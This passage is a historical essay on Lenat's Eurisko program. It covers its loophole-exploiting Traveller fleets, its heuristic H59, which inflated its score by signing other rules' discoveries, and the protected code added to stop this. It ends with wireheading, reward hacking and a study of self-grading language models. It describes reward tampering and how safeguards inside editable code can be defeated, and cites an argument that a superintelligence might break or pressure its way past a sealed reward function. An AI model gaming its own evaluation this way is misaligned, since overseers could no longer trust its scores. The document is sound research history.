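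The giants lost because a larger fleet fires more shots and also takes longer to wear down. Pete attributes the win to Lanchester's law, a formula from military theory. In its usual form, it measures a fleet's strength as the effectiveness of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, which more than offset each giant's 14-fold advantage in effectiveness. By the same arithmetic, about 25 giants as good as these would have held the swarm to a draw, so a conventional fleet could have matched it.

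The tournament barely tested this. Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents gave up within a round or two. Most battles lasted two to four hours, but most of Lenat's took a few minutes. His opponent in the final had a similar fleet, with heavy armor, low agility and few large weapons. A battle between the two might have gone either way, but it never took place because Lenat had something his opponent lacked.

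### Lifeboats, crews and other loopholes

In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet could not be destroyed because its last ship, a lifeboat, was too small and agile for the enemy to hit. Traveller players roll dice to see whether a shot hits, with adjustments for the target's size and agility. Housman confirms that for some ships, the adjustments required a roll that the dice could not produce. After this chance result, Eurisko adopted a design rule to include one such ship in every fleet.

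A very general heuristic then started a search for something that could destroy a lifeboat. The resulting ship had no armor, the slowest possible engines, the best guidance computer available, and a single huge accelerator. Other players ignored this gun because its broad beam glanced off armored ships, but it was very easy to aim. An ordinary warship would have easily destroyed the lifeboat killer, and nobody would have built it for any other purpose.

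The lifeboats were valuable because the rules let a player withdraw damaged ships and repair them, as long as something remained in front. In the final, Lenat told his opponent what he would do if he began to lose. He would leave one unhittable lifeboat in the line, withdraw and completely repair all his other ships, and start the battle again, as many times as it took. His opponent had no lifeboats and no way to destroy one, so after a few calculations he surrendered. Lenat says he was a little disappointed that no other entrant had thought of a ship like this.

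Another loophole was in how the rules handled crew losses. A hit that killed crew members reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. However, the surviving fleet lists in *Note to Self* and collins355's *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* give the main class a crew of 131. The same trick would have worked if those ships needed no more than 100 people, so Lenat may have simplified the numbers or had another design in mind.

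Eurisko also found a use for weapons that did no good in combat. Most of its ships carried a single laser among about 50 weapon batteries, just to absorb damage. Under the rules, a hit destroyed a battery if the ship had several of that type, but only weakened it if the ship had one. A lone laser could therefore take several hits that would otherwise have damaged the missiles.

The fleet also relied on drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship discards after use. A player in Pete's discussion argued that the referees should have disqualified the fleet because it could reach the battle but not necessarily leave. Another replied that the rules required the squadron only to be able to make the jump.

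Human players found some of these loopholes too. Looking back on 1981, Housman remarked that asteroid ships with missiles had won "tournaments", in the plural, although *Note to Self* describes the winning fleets at the other two conventions as conventional. He also complained that designers were buying single batteries to take advantage of the damage rule. The runner-up at San Mateo brought a fleet much like the winner's without Eurisko's help. A clever person with the rulebooks could therefore have come up with the idea behind the main battle line. The lifeboats and the ships designed to destroy them seem to have been Eurisko's alone, at least in that tournament.

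### The 1982 fleet

For 1982, the organizers prohibited repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ships nearly worthless. They also made large guns much cheaper. Eurisko had to design a new fleet, although many of its more general heuristics about the game still applied. Lenat says that the "nearly extreme" heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defense, and that this ship became important to the new fleet.

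By his account, the 1982 fleet was close to the reverse of its predecessor. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armor. Experienced players had jeered at the first fleet for having few large guns, and they jeered at this one for being unarmored and having no large guns, even though such guns were now cheap. The fleet won at the University of Maryland that July, and the opponent in the final again resigned before any shots were fired.

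A stranger and better-known version comes from *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), a New Yorker article about underdogs who win by ignoring convention. A gamer reposted its passage on Eurisko in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. According to the passage, the 1982 rules made a fleet's overall agility important. Gladwell quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko responded by having any damaged ship sink itself to restore the fleet's agility.

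Lenat's 1983 paper doesn't mention ships that destroy themselves. It is the better source because he submitted it a month after the tournament, while he spoke to Gladwell 27 years after the events. Some of what he told Gladwell is wrong. He said the 1981 ships had no defense or mobility and would sink after one hit, but they had very thick armor, which Eurisko had given up agility to get. He seems to have confused them with the unarmored ships of 1982. A player in the doomhunk discussion also mixed up the years, remembering tiny agile ships in 1981 and heavily armored ones in 1982.

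The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns how the ships were built and the other how they fought. A copy of Housman's draft, dated February 4, 1982, was among Lenat's computer files, and some of its changes would have rewarded this tactic. It proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, and letting faster ships attack the enemy's rear as long as they had an advantage of two agility points over the enemy fleet. Ships that lost that advantage would have to return. According to a reviewer's note in the draft, a fleet's agility would depend only on the ships still in the battle. A fast fleet could therefore have kept its advantage by getting rid of its damaged ships.

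It is unclear whether the organizers adopted these proposals. Housman wrote that he would use them in consolation games in 1982 and in regular play only after official approval. A player in Pete's discussion points out that the published rules had no provision for scuttling a ship, so doing it would have required a special rule or a referee's decision. The draft also included a scoring system that counted an abandoned ship as a loss at its full original price, so the tactic would have hurt a fleet's score in any battle decided on points.

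A list of the 1982 fleet might settle the matter, but neither Pete nor *Note to Self* could find one. Lenat's fast, unarmored ships are well documented. The self-destruction is plausible, but Lenat's memory is the only source for it.

### Did the organizers threaten to end the contest?

Lenat did not enter in 1983. In 1984 he told Johnson that the organizers had been very unhappy about his second win and had asked him not to compete again. They said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He told Gladwell that they had said they would do so if he entered at all.

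Both accounts come from the same man, and no statement from the organizers confirms the threat. His 1983 paper makes the timing a little odd. He revised it in October 1982, three months after the second win, yet it discusses the rule changes planned for July 1983, including an end to drop tanks. "We look forward to the new challenge," he wrote. Either the organizers made the threat later, or he did not take it seriously at first.

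Traveller players tell several versions of how Lenat came to stop competing. In the discussion that doomhunk began, some remembered a ban. Another player cited a document saying that the organizers had persuaded Lenat to stay away, and had also read that they offered him the title "Grand Admiral of the Imperium" for doing so. It seems safe to say that the organizers wanted him to stop competing and that he agreed. The threat is credible, but only one witness reported it.

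In the continuation of *Eurisko and TCS*, Don McKinney recalls asking Loren Wiseman of Game Designers' Workshop, Traveller's publisher, why nobody had invited Lenat to help fix the rules. Wiseman answered that they had not thought of it.

### What the two wins are evidence for

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies in the rules, accidental interactions among them, and "unrealistic loopholes" that their designers had not foreseen. He did not claim that it had learned anything about war, and little of what it found would help anyone design a real navy. That did not bother him, because he had set out to win the tournament. AI researchers now call this kind of success specification gaming when it defeats the designer's purpose. Eurisko's use of loopholes served Lenat's purpose and was a problem only for the contest's organizers.

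Lenat had expected the game's lack of realism to help. Any hundred-page model of the world is bound to have gaps, and most players never looked for them because they designed fleets by analogy with real ones. Eurisko had no common sense to limit its designs. In a comment that a player posted in the continuation of *Eurisko and TCS*, Marc Miller of Game Designers' Workshop later said that Lenat had treated the game as a closed, finite system, and that AI could deal with such systems.

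Traveller also suited Eurisko in other ways. A program could simulate the whole contest, using nothing but time, and determine for certain which fleet had won. Few people had explored the possibilities, so a program could still make discoveries without understanding the game deeply. Lenat lists these among the conditions for automated discovery, along with a search space too large for exhaustive methods. He thought that Traveller and microchip design met the conditions best of Eurisko's task domains, and only in those two did Eurisko find both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. He admits that the argument is circular, since he drew up the list after seeing where the program had done well.

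It is harder to say whether Eurisko needed its heuristics to win. A simpler program might have done as well by mutating fleets, simulating thousands of battles and keeping the winners. Some players in the continuation of *Eurisko and TCS* suggested combining a battle simulator with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new designs from the most successful old ones. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post, proposed testing the question by experiment. The post also noted that Lenat's later work based on Eurisko did not seem to have produced anything else of practical benefit.

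Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only a week or so before the tournament. He said a week would not have been enough in 1981, but by 1982 Eurisko had general heuristics to build on. If it really had only a week, that would be good evidence that it had learned something it could transfer. But Lenat had Housman's draft five months earlier, which proposed ending repairs and dealing with unhittable ships, so he could have begun preparing long before the rules were final.

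Another of Lenat's experiments supports his view more directly. He had Eurisko simulate the evolution of animals, with the fittest reproducing in each generation. The animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, because the program had learned which changes belong together. One animal acquired thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports no such comparison for Traveller, which would have required running the same search with the design rules switched off.

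## How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat also reports no Traveller run in which Eurisko worked entirely without him. The program ran overnight on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers built for Lisp, and he reviewed the results each morning, or after about every 12 hours of machine time. He writes that he removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and Eurisko with 40 percent.

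The morning reviews make Eurisko less useful as a precedent, because a program that improves with a person's help is weaker evidence for self-improvement than one that improves alone. A heuristic that Lenat rewarded was more likely to run the next night and to become the model for new heuristics, so Eurisko's measure of success depended partly on his opinion.

In Lenat's account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest. He also occasionally noticed mistakes in its design rules. He thought the program would have corrected these by itself, but only after wasting an "inordinate" amount of time. Yet he adds that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. The two statements are consistent if he meant that Eurisko alone would not have had a winning fleet ready in time for the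 July tournament.

It's odd that Lenat gives Eurisko only 40% of the credit when it had all the original ideas, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at the 60/40 split. He may have been counting his preparations, which included typing in the 146 Traveller concepts and supplying the starting fleet, or he may have thought the morning reviews mattered more than his description suggests.

The figure probably applies only to the first win. The same sentence appears in Lenat's 1982 paper, which gives the running time as roughly 500 hours. The 1,300-hour total comes from the 1983 paper, which also covers the second tournament. Lenat gives no separate estimate for the 1982 fleet. Such an estimate would be more informative, because by then Eurisko had its own general heuristics about the game and should have needed less help.

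Five hundred hours would mean about 40 reviews at the rate Lenat describes. He published no record of what he deleted, so it is hard to judge how much the reviews contributed. His part was small if Eurisko produced only a few bad rules, but if most were bad, he was doing much of the selecting, which is the hard part of any search that works by generating variants. In the H13 experiment, only 2 of the 298 variants were potentially useful, which suggests that bad rules may have been common. In Traveller, though, simulated battles tested the designs independently of Lenat's taste, so rewarding a bad design rule could not make the fleets that followed it win.

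### Human help in other subjects

Mathematics had no such check, and people did more of the work there. Eurisko began with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed them in an effort that began at Carnegie Mellon in 1978. They replaced many narrow rules with a few general ones, which is the kind of improvement one would hope for from a program that studies its own heuristics.

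Lenat also improved Eurisko's discoveries himself. He "hand-smoothed" most of its concepts in number theory, for example by replacing a valid but slow method of factoring with a fast one. In about 500 hours of running, Eurisko considered another thousand mathematical concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed the ratings, but he doesn't say who inspected them or by what standard.

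James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, made the most important intervention in Eurisko's microchip design work. Eurisko combined regions of semiconductor and simulated how charge moved through them. It quickly reinvented well-known components such as the silicon diode, but Gibbons decided that it was working at too low a level. The team had it design paths of conduction instead, and Gibbons took on the job of finding ways to build any interesting designs. They first tried systematic searches, which found a very compact flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) by luck. When they went back to heuristics, rules about symmetry led almost immediately to a simple device that computes two logical functions at the same time. Eurisko's heuristics do seem to have produced that result, but only after an expert had chosen the level at which they could work.

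Lenat's wording sometimes makes it impossible to tell whether he or Eurisko did the work. For example, in his second 1983 paper, he writes that a heuristic "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel tenders, the ships that hold a fleet's reserve fuel behind the line of battle. Damaged ships in front could then trade places with fresh ones behind. The heuristic, which came from AM, was to give a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling. Applying it to a fleet, by giving one ship two jobs, is a much bigger step. If Eurisko made that connection mechanically, it is among the most impressive things the program did, but Lenat may have made it himself after seeing the heuristic, in which case Eurisko only gave him the idea.

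### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism of AM

The main published criticism concerned AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that much artificial intelligence research produced large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left other researchers with nothing solid to build on. They used AM as their example because its techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

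Many of their questions were about how the thesis differed from the code. They asked where AM kept the rules that suggested new tasks, and how a rule could have a condition that began "After trying to". They also asked whether the rules in the thesis existed as separate rules in the program.

Lenat conceded most of the details in a response he drafted in October 1982, before the criticism appeared in print. He agreed that parts of the thesis were sloppy and confirmed several of Ritchie and Hanna's guesses about how the program worked. He had often coded several of the printed rules together, so AM had about 150 rules, some very large, rather than 243. But he maintained that he had described the control structure correctly and that the complications were inside the rules. He also denied that what he had called "hacks" were tailored to mathematics; he had meant knowledge about writing code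 in Interlisp, the Lisp dialect he used. He agreed with their general complaint about reporting standards and regretted only that they had chosen his program to illustrate it.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's published reply to Ritchie and Hanna, attributes much of AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. It also raises the question of "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. This was a larger concession than any in the draft, because it moved credit away from the heuristics, which Lenat had presented as the source of AM's power.

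AM's best-known discovery shows why the question matters. After AM loosened its test for equality into a test for equal length, its CANONIZE rule searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. It found that it could replace every element with the symbol T, so a list of three colors and a list of three cities both became T, T, T. AM made a concept of such lists, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

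In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Kenneth Haase, who was building his own discovery program at MIT, argues that the connection between these lists and numbers came from Lenat. He grants that this could be called a merely philosophical complaint, since joining two of the lists works like addition whatever anyone calls them. He is more troubled that CANONIZE could recognize only a handful of simple changes to lists, so it could do nothing further with the concept it had just produced. AM used CANONIZE only once, successfully, to get from sets to arithmetic. It is natural to suspect that Lenat had arithmetic in mind when he wrote the rule, though Haase doesn't accuse him of this.

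The complaint about obscurity applies even more strongly to Eurisko than to AM, because Lenat listed AM's rules in an appendix to his thesis but published only a small sample of Eurisko's. The complaint about merged rules applies less, because Eurisko's slots separated the pieces that AM had lumped together. Lenat's power to interpret results matters for the mathematics but hardly at all for Traveller, where his opponents resigned because of what the fleet could do.

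The morning reviews are a problem that AM did not have to the same degree. Lenat told Johnson that he had planned to write down AM's knowledge beforehand, set the program loose and then not "do anything to it". He dropped that condition for Eurisko.

### Why nobody could check

Some of Lenat's colleagues reviewed the project at the time. Hayes-Roth (1983) wrote the three-page *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* that May, and Stanford's library catalogue lists Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors. The review is among Feigenbaum's papers, in a folder of project reviews from Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project. The catalogue entry doesn't show whether the review was favorable.

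People outside Stanford had little to examine. Lenat's thesis told readers which files to take if they wanted to "steal AM", but he did not release Eurisko in the same way. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public* that Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private and, when people asked in recent decades, said he had not kept a copy of either program.

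Haase came closest to independently checking Lenat's work. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he reports talking with Lenat, spending some hours with Eurisko at Xerox PARC, and building a first version of his own program, Cyrano. He worked almost directly from Lenat's descriptions and copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of representing concepts. This version reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, which is decent evidence that AM's results did not depend on a trick Lenat had left out of his papers. It is not a replication of Eurisko, because Haase reports no fleets or improved heuristics from it, and he redesigned the next version around his own theory. *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, from Paraprogramming Dispatches, also mentions a textbook by Steven Tanimoto that describes a basic imitation of AM called Pythagoras.

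In 1987 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. He made the criticism in *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), a message to an artificial intelligence mailing list. He suspected that AM's heuristics were not important, and that its basic operations for creating concepts led to so many interesting ones that a program could find them by trying everything, without too much extra computation. He was still testing this idea, but he already had some support from the work of Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of such operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other concepts.

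If Dietterich was right, much of the credit for AM belongs to whoever chose its operations and starting concepts. Haase accepts part of this. Multiplication was one step from AM's starting point and the operation for finding divisors was five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. But he thinks AM's real achievement was defining intermediate concepts, such as numbers and primes, that made the later ones recognizable as interesting. Nobody ran a comparable brute-force test against Eurisko's heuristics.

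### Reasons for doubt and for belief

Some later readers doubted that Eurisko had worked as described. They had no code to inspect, and nearly everything they knew about it came from Lenat. Some compared it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. The comparison partly fits Eurisko's work in mathematics, where Lenat helped decide which results counted. It fits Traveller poorly, because Lenat's hopes could not affect how a fleet performed against a stranger's.

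Traveller players have also found details in Lenat's stories that don't match the published rules, and some have concluded that he embellished them. A favorite example is his story of ships that sank themselves to preserve a fleet's agility. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, which came out in 1983, soon after the second tournament, mentions such a ship, so Lenat did not invent the story for Gladwell in 2009. This doesn't establish that the rules allowed the maneuver.

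A better reason to believe the papers is that they report so much failure, from Eurisko's poor record of finding heuristics in mathematics to the bugs in its control code. Someone inventing results to impress people would probably have given his program more than 40 percent of the credit for its greatest success. Other people also worked with Eurisko. Greiner helped create the language it was built on, Gibbons assessed its microchip designs, and the programmer Ramano Rao used it in the summer of 1981 to begin work on inventing new games.

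Eurisko probably did produce the designs and heuristics that Lenat describes. It is unclear how many of the good heuristics would have survived, or how long that would have taken, if nobody had been removing the bad ones. Going by Lenat's own figures, Eurisko is a precedent for a person and a program working together to improve the program.

### The source code found in 2023

In November 2023, about three months after Lenat's death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame was rereading the passage in the AM thesis about stealing the program. "AM" is a useless search term, so White_Flame searched for the names of its files. The search led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory that Bruce Baumgart maintains. A password had protected Lenat's directories there until he died, which explains why earlier searches had found nothing. The directories contained AM, Eurisko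 and some files related to Traveller.

In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame notes that one of the main files in the recovered AM code is much newer than the others, and that Lenat split another in two after writing the thesis. Older versions of the newer file are still in the archive and may be needed to make the program work. Anyone who gets AM running will therefore have to show that it is the same program Lenat described in 1976.

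Eurisko was easier to revive. In 2024 a user called seveno4 ran it in Medley Interlisp, a modern version of the Lisp system on Xerox's machines, and White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes". Anyone can now do the same with the instructions that seveno4 published alongside Lenat's code, which are to compile and load a single file, then start Eurisko with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints.

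This settles the most basic doubt, since a program called Eurisko exists and runs, but it shows little about what the program can do. Neither White_Flame's account nor seveno4's instructions include any concept or heuristic that the revived program has found. A useful test would need to run the program for a long time with nobody intervening, then compare its results with those in Lenat's papers.

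The fate of the Traveller material is less clear. White_Flame found that the Traveller files were mixed in with Eurisko's and would take more work to sort out. In January 2024, White_Flame added a rough guide to Lenat's directories. Housman's proposed tournament rules survive, but they are only a document. To repeat the 1981 experiment, someone would need the 146 Traveller concepts, the battle simulator and the starting fleet. White_Flame doesn't say whether these survive in full, and seveno4's instructions cover only the general program.

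A saved copy of Eurisko's Traveller records from that summer would be especially valuable because every unit has a slot for its creator, so one could count how many of the design rules came from Lenat and how many from other heuristics. That would not show which rules he had deleted, or how often he had raised the Worth of one he liked. To measure the effect of the morning reviews, someone would have to run the program twice from the same starting fleet, once with a person weeding out heuristics and once without.

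## The heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries

Counting creator slots would show who discovered what only if the slots were accurate, and Eurisko's heuristics could write to such records themselves. H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, reached a near-perfect Worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko had made a valuable conjecture.

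### How Eurisko gave credit

A discovery program has to decide which of its rules deserve more use. This is hard because a good result usually comes at the end of a chain, in which one heuristic proposed the task, another created the concept and another produced an observation about it. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Eurisko recorded the creators of each unit and the discoverers of each conjecture. If a conjecture proved valuable, its discoverers gained Worth.

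Lenat doesn't print the formula for these gains. The gains mattered because Eurisko favored heuristics with high Worth and tried to generalize those that often succeeded, so successful rules produced new ones. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, compare Eurisko with natural ecosystems and markets, and describe its heuristics as competing for processing time based on their scores. Errors in the scores therefore also misdirected the program's next steps.

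H59's Worth quickly rose to 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see what made it so good. They watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the discoverers of new conjectures with high Worth. Lenat mentions nothing else that it did. He gives no date, but the three heuristics he added for the Traveller battles in 1981 are H61 to H63. If the numbers follow the order of creation, H59 is slightly older than the winning fleet.

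A heuristic that discovers nothing can end up with the highest Worth, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every heuristic starts with a Worth of 500, and that each heuristic credited with a conjecture gains 50 points if the conjecture succeeds and loses 25 if it fails. Heuristics A, B and C make ten conjectures between them, and six succeed. A fourth heuristic, Signer, makes none but adds its name to all six successes.

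| Heuristic (invented) | Successes with its name | Failures with its name | Final Worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 1 | 625 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 575 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| Signer | 6 | 0 | 800 |

Signer gets credit for every other rule's successes, and it has no failures because it signs only after the results are in. Dividing the credit would not solve the problem. If the two rules named on each success split the 50 points, Signer would still finish first, with 650, and A would drop to 550 because Signer would be taking points that A had earned.

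The flaw in this example is that a heuristic can join the list after the conjecture's value is known. An obvious fix is to close the list at the moment of discovery, but Eurisko's heuristics could also have changed the code that closed it.

### Why an ordinary safeguard would not hold

Lenat writes that it was "particularly difficult" to prevent a "generic type of finessing" of the evaluation mechanism. The word "generic" suggests that H59 was not the only rule of its kind, though he describes no other. He explains that prevention was difficult because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, and so would have had access to any safeguard.

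If Lenat had written a heuristic forbidding rules to put their names on other rules' conjectures, it would have been a unit like any other, with slots that Eurisko could edit and a Worth that it could lower. Most edits to the ban would have achieved nothing. But any edit that happened to weaken it would have allowed a rule like H59 to collect Worth again, and that Worth would have kept the rule running. Blind changes and a scoring system that rewarded the wrong thing could have been enough to defeat the ban, even if no heuristic was designed to target it.

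Lenat finally moved a small part of the code into a protected "meta-level" that no heuristic could change. This was a retreat from his principle that a single body of rules should apply to everything, including itself. He doesn't say what he protected, but to stop H59, it would have needed to include at least the code that recorded discoverers and converted those records into Worth.

### What the protected code left open

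Miller and Drexler pointed out that a frozen layer prevents this parasitism only if it contains everything that assigns value. In Eurisko, ordinary heuristics assigned some of it. Generalize-rare-predicate, for example, lowered the Worth of a test that things seldom passed and raised the Worth of broader ones. If such rules stay outside the protected layer, they can evolve to assign unearned Worth. Moving them inside prevents this, but then a large part of the program can't improve, and Eurisko would have lost much of the flexibility that distinguished it from AM.

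Miller and Drexler also expected a ban on self-reward to produce indirect forms of it. Suppose heuristic J regularly gives heuristic K a high score. A variant of K that happens to raise J's score will do better than the original, because the scores J gives will then carry more weight. Miller and Drexler call this a kickback and think it would be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no competing strategy can displace once it is common. They base this prediction on game theory and report no case of Eurisko's heuristics doing it. They present their ideas in general as hypotheses to be tested.

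Infinite loops were a more familiar problem. According to Miller and Drexler, Lenat reported that Eurisko consistently got stuck in them when it ran for long periods, and he partly controlled this by adjusting sets of heuristics by hand. Johnson describes mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly. Such a heuristic wastes time without falsifying any record, so protecting the records would not stop it.

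Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that heuristics could spend but not create. Each heuristic would pay for processing time and other heuristics' services, and charge its users a fee that included a royalty for its creators. New money would enter the system only when outside people or programs paid for results. A group of heuristics that only rewarded each other would go broke, because it would have running costs but no outside income. Nobody would then have to freeze the rules for judging intermediate steps, so those rules could keep evolving.

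This would deal with kickbacks better than with H59, because signing another rule's conjecture diverts royalties without creating new money, as in the invented example with divided credit. Another part of the proposal would stop H59 by having creators agree on their shares by contract beforehand and preventing programs from altering each other's property. That part is also a protected layer, but it is much smaller and does not specify which discoveries are interesting.

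The protected code probably limited Eurisko little in practice, because the program's changes to its control code had only produced bugs. The limit would matter more for a program that was good at rewriting itself. If such a program can't change its scoring code, it can get better at earning Worth but can't correct a mistake in how its designer defined Worth.

### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

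After H59, Lenat describes a second bug, which he considers even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", a heuristic arose stating that all machine-synthesized heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was itself machine-synthesized, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate, which solved the problem.

Lenat gives no further details of the experiment and doesn't say how many other heuristics were deleted first. He rightly calls the outcome lucky, because it depended on the order of deletion. If the rule had been near the end of the list, Eurisko would have lost most of the heuristics it had ever created. The rule could delete any of them, including itself, because Eurisko didn't separate the rules used to evaluate heuristics from the heuristics being evaluated.

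The rule to delete machine-made heuristics was not completely foolish. Hardly any of the variants in Lenat's H13 experiment had been useful, so it was reasonable to infer from Eurisko's record that machine-made heuristics were nearly always bad. The mistake was to delete them all at once. Protecting the scoring code would not have prevented this, because Eurisko needed to be able to delete heuristics. It had been right to delete H12′, the useless variant of H12.

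### How the story changed in retelling

Lenat's 1983 paper says that the heuristic H59 attached its name to conjectures. According to Johnson, who interviewed Lenat the following year, it searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Miller and Drexler's account, it listed itself as a creator of other heuristics, and its score reached the maximum. In a similar 2008 account, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a "parasite" rule that added itself to the list of rules that had proposed highly rated rules.

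The trick is the same in every version, but the later ones make it sound as if H59 had taken credit for Eurisko's improvements to itself. Lenat claims only that H59 took credit for conjectures. He may have told the story differently in conversation, which would explain Johnson's version, but the 1983 paper is the earliest account and comes from the person who found the bug.

Johnson also drew a moral from the story, writing that the heuristic H59 "in effect, had learned how to cheat", whereas Lenat had called it a bug.

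In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for a self-improving AI that would reliably benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) quotes Lenat's account of both bugs in full. In that section, called "Wireheading 2", he described the danger of a self-modifying system wrecking or exploiting its own goals as "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought Lenat's problem and its solution arguably marked the beginning of the field.

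Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. He wanted the AI to treat any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly dangerous, and to avoid such changes until it could predict their consequences. At first this is the same ban as Lenat's, as he acknowledges, except that the AI would hold it as knowledge supplied by its programmers. The ban would loosen as the AI became better at prediction and able to improve its goal system safely.

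This probably wouldn't have caught H59. The rule wrote a name in a list and made no explicit reference to goals. To recognize the change as dangerous, a system would already have to know that the list affects Worth and that Worth affects everything else. Yudkowsky also insists that subgoals can't promote themselves, because a higher-level process chooses every action by how well it serves the final goals. Eurisko had no such process. Its heuristics gained influence through their scores, so one of them was able to promote itself. Yudkowsky seems to have been aware of the difference, since he describes Eurisko's search as too unintelligent to foresee the results of a change before making it.

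The story later entered the academic literature on AI risk. Yampolskiy's 2014 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* calls examples of wireheading by machines very rare and gives two, both from Eurisko. One is H59, described in Omohundro's words. The other is a first-person account of leaving Eurisko running overnight and often finding it "dead" the next morning, because it had come to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries and could avoid errors by doing nothing. Yampolskiy credits this quotation to Lenat's 1983 work on Eurisko, but it is not in the paper that describes H59, and its origin is unclear. The failure is plausible for such a program, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two bugs.

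### Specification gaming and wireheading

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the designers wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces it to the use of proxies. For example, developers can't measure directly whether a program works, so they reward a model for passing tests. The report's early examples come from a collection DeepMind published in 2020. In one, a boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect bonus items and never finishes the race. In another, a robot claw hovers in front of a ball so that the person judging it thinks it has grasped the ball.

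In AI, wireheading means that a system raises its own reward signal directly instead of earning the reward. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the reward centers of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it without rest, lost interest in food and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, in which the system interferes with the measurement. In other kinds, the measurement works as designed but is a poor measure of what people wanted.

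By this definition H59 is a case of wireheading, though a slightly indirect one, because it falsified the records from which Eurisko calculated H59's Worth rather than writing 999 in the Worth slot itself. The fleets that exploited gaps in the Traveller rules were not wireheading, since they really did win their battles.

People disagree about whether a more intelligent system would do this. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that it is a fallacy to expect every AI to end up pursuing its own indicator of success. An AI whose goal is to reduce traffic accidents judges possible futures by how many accidents they contain. If it foresees a future in which its goal system has broken down and reports enormous success, it will treat that as a malfunction to avoid. Yampolskiy knew this argument but concluded that wireheading is still an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.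 He added to the objections to sealing off the reward function, arguing that a superintelligent system might break the seal, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI having goals about the world. H59 had no goals, so it isn't evidence for or against the argument. Eurisko made new heuristics by changing old ones and kept the ones that scored well. Lenat doesn't say which rule H59 came from, but a small edit to a bookkeeping rule could have been enough to produce it. The result looked like cheating to people who knew what the list of discoverers was for, but no part of Eurisko represented the idea of deserving credit, so nothing in it could have intended to take credit unfairly.

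### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested whether language models develop the same fault when their own grades determine their rewards. In their theoretical argument, rewards run from 0 to 1, a system can always take an action that makes its measured reward 1, and honest work earns at most a lower average, *r*. The system values a reward one step in the future at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it manipulates the measurement at every step, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). If it does honest work for the first step and manipulates from then on, its total is at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is always positive, so a system that maximizes measured reward will never do the honest work.

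For the experiment they trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds. After every round, an algorithm made the model's output more likely if it had earned more than the recent average and less likely if it had earned less. There were three versions:

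- **Control:** the model did the task, and an outside score was its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade for its own answer was its reward.

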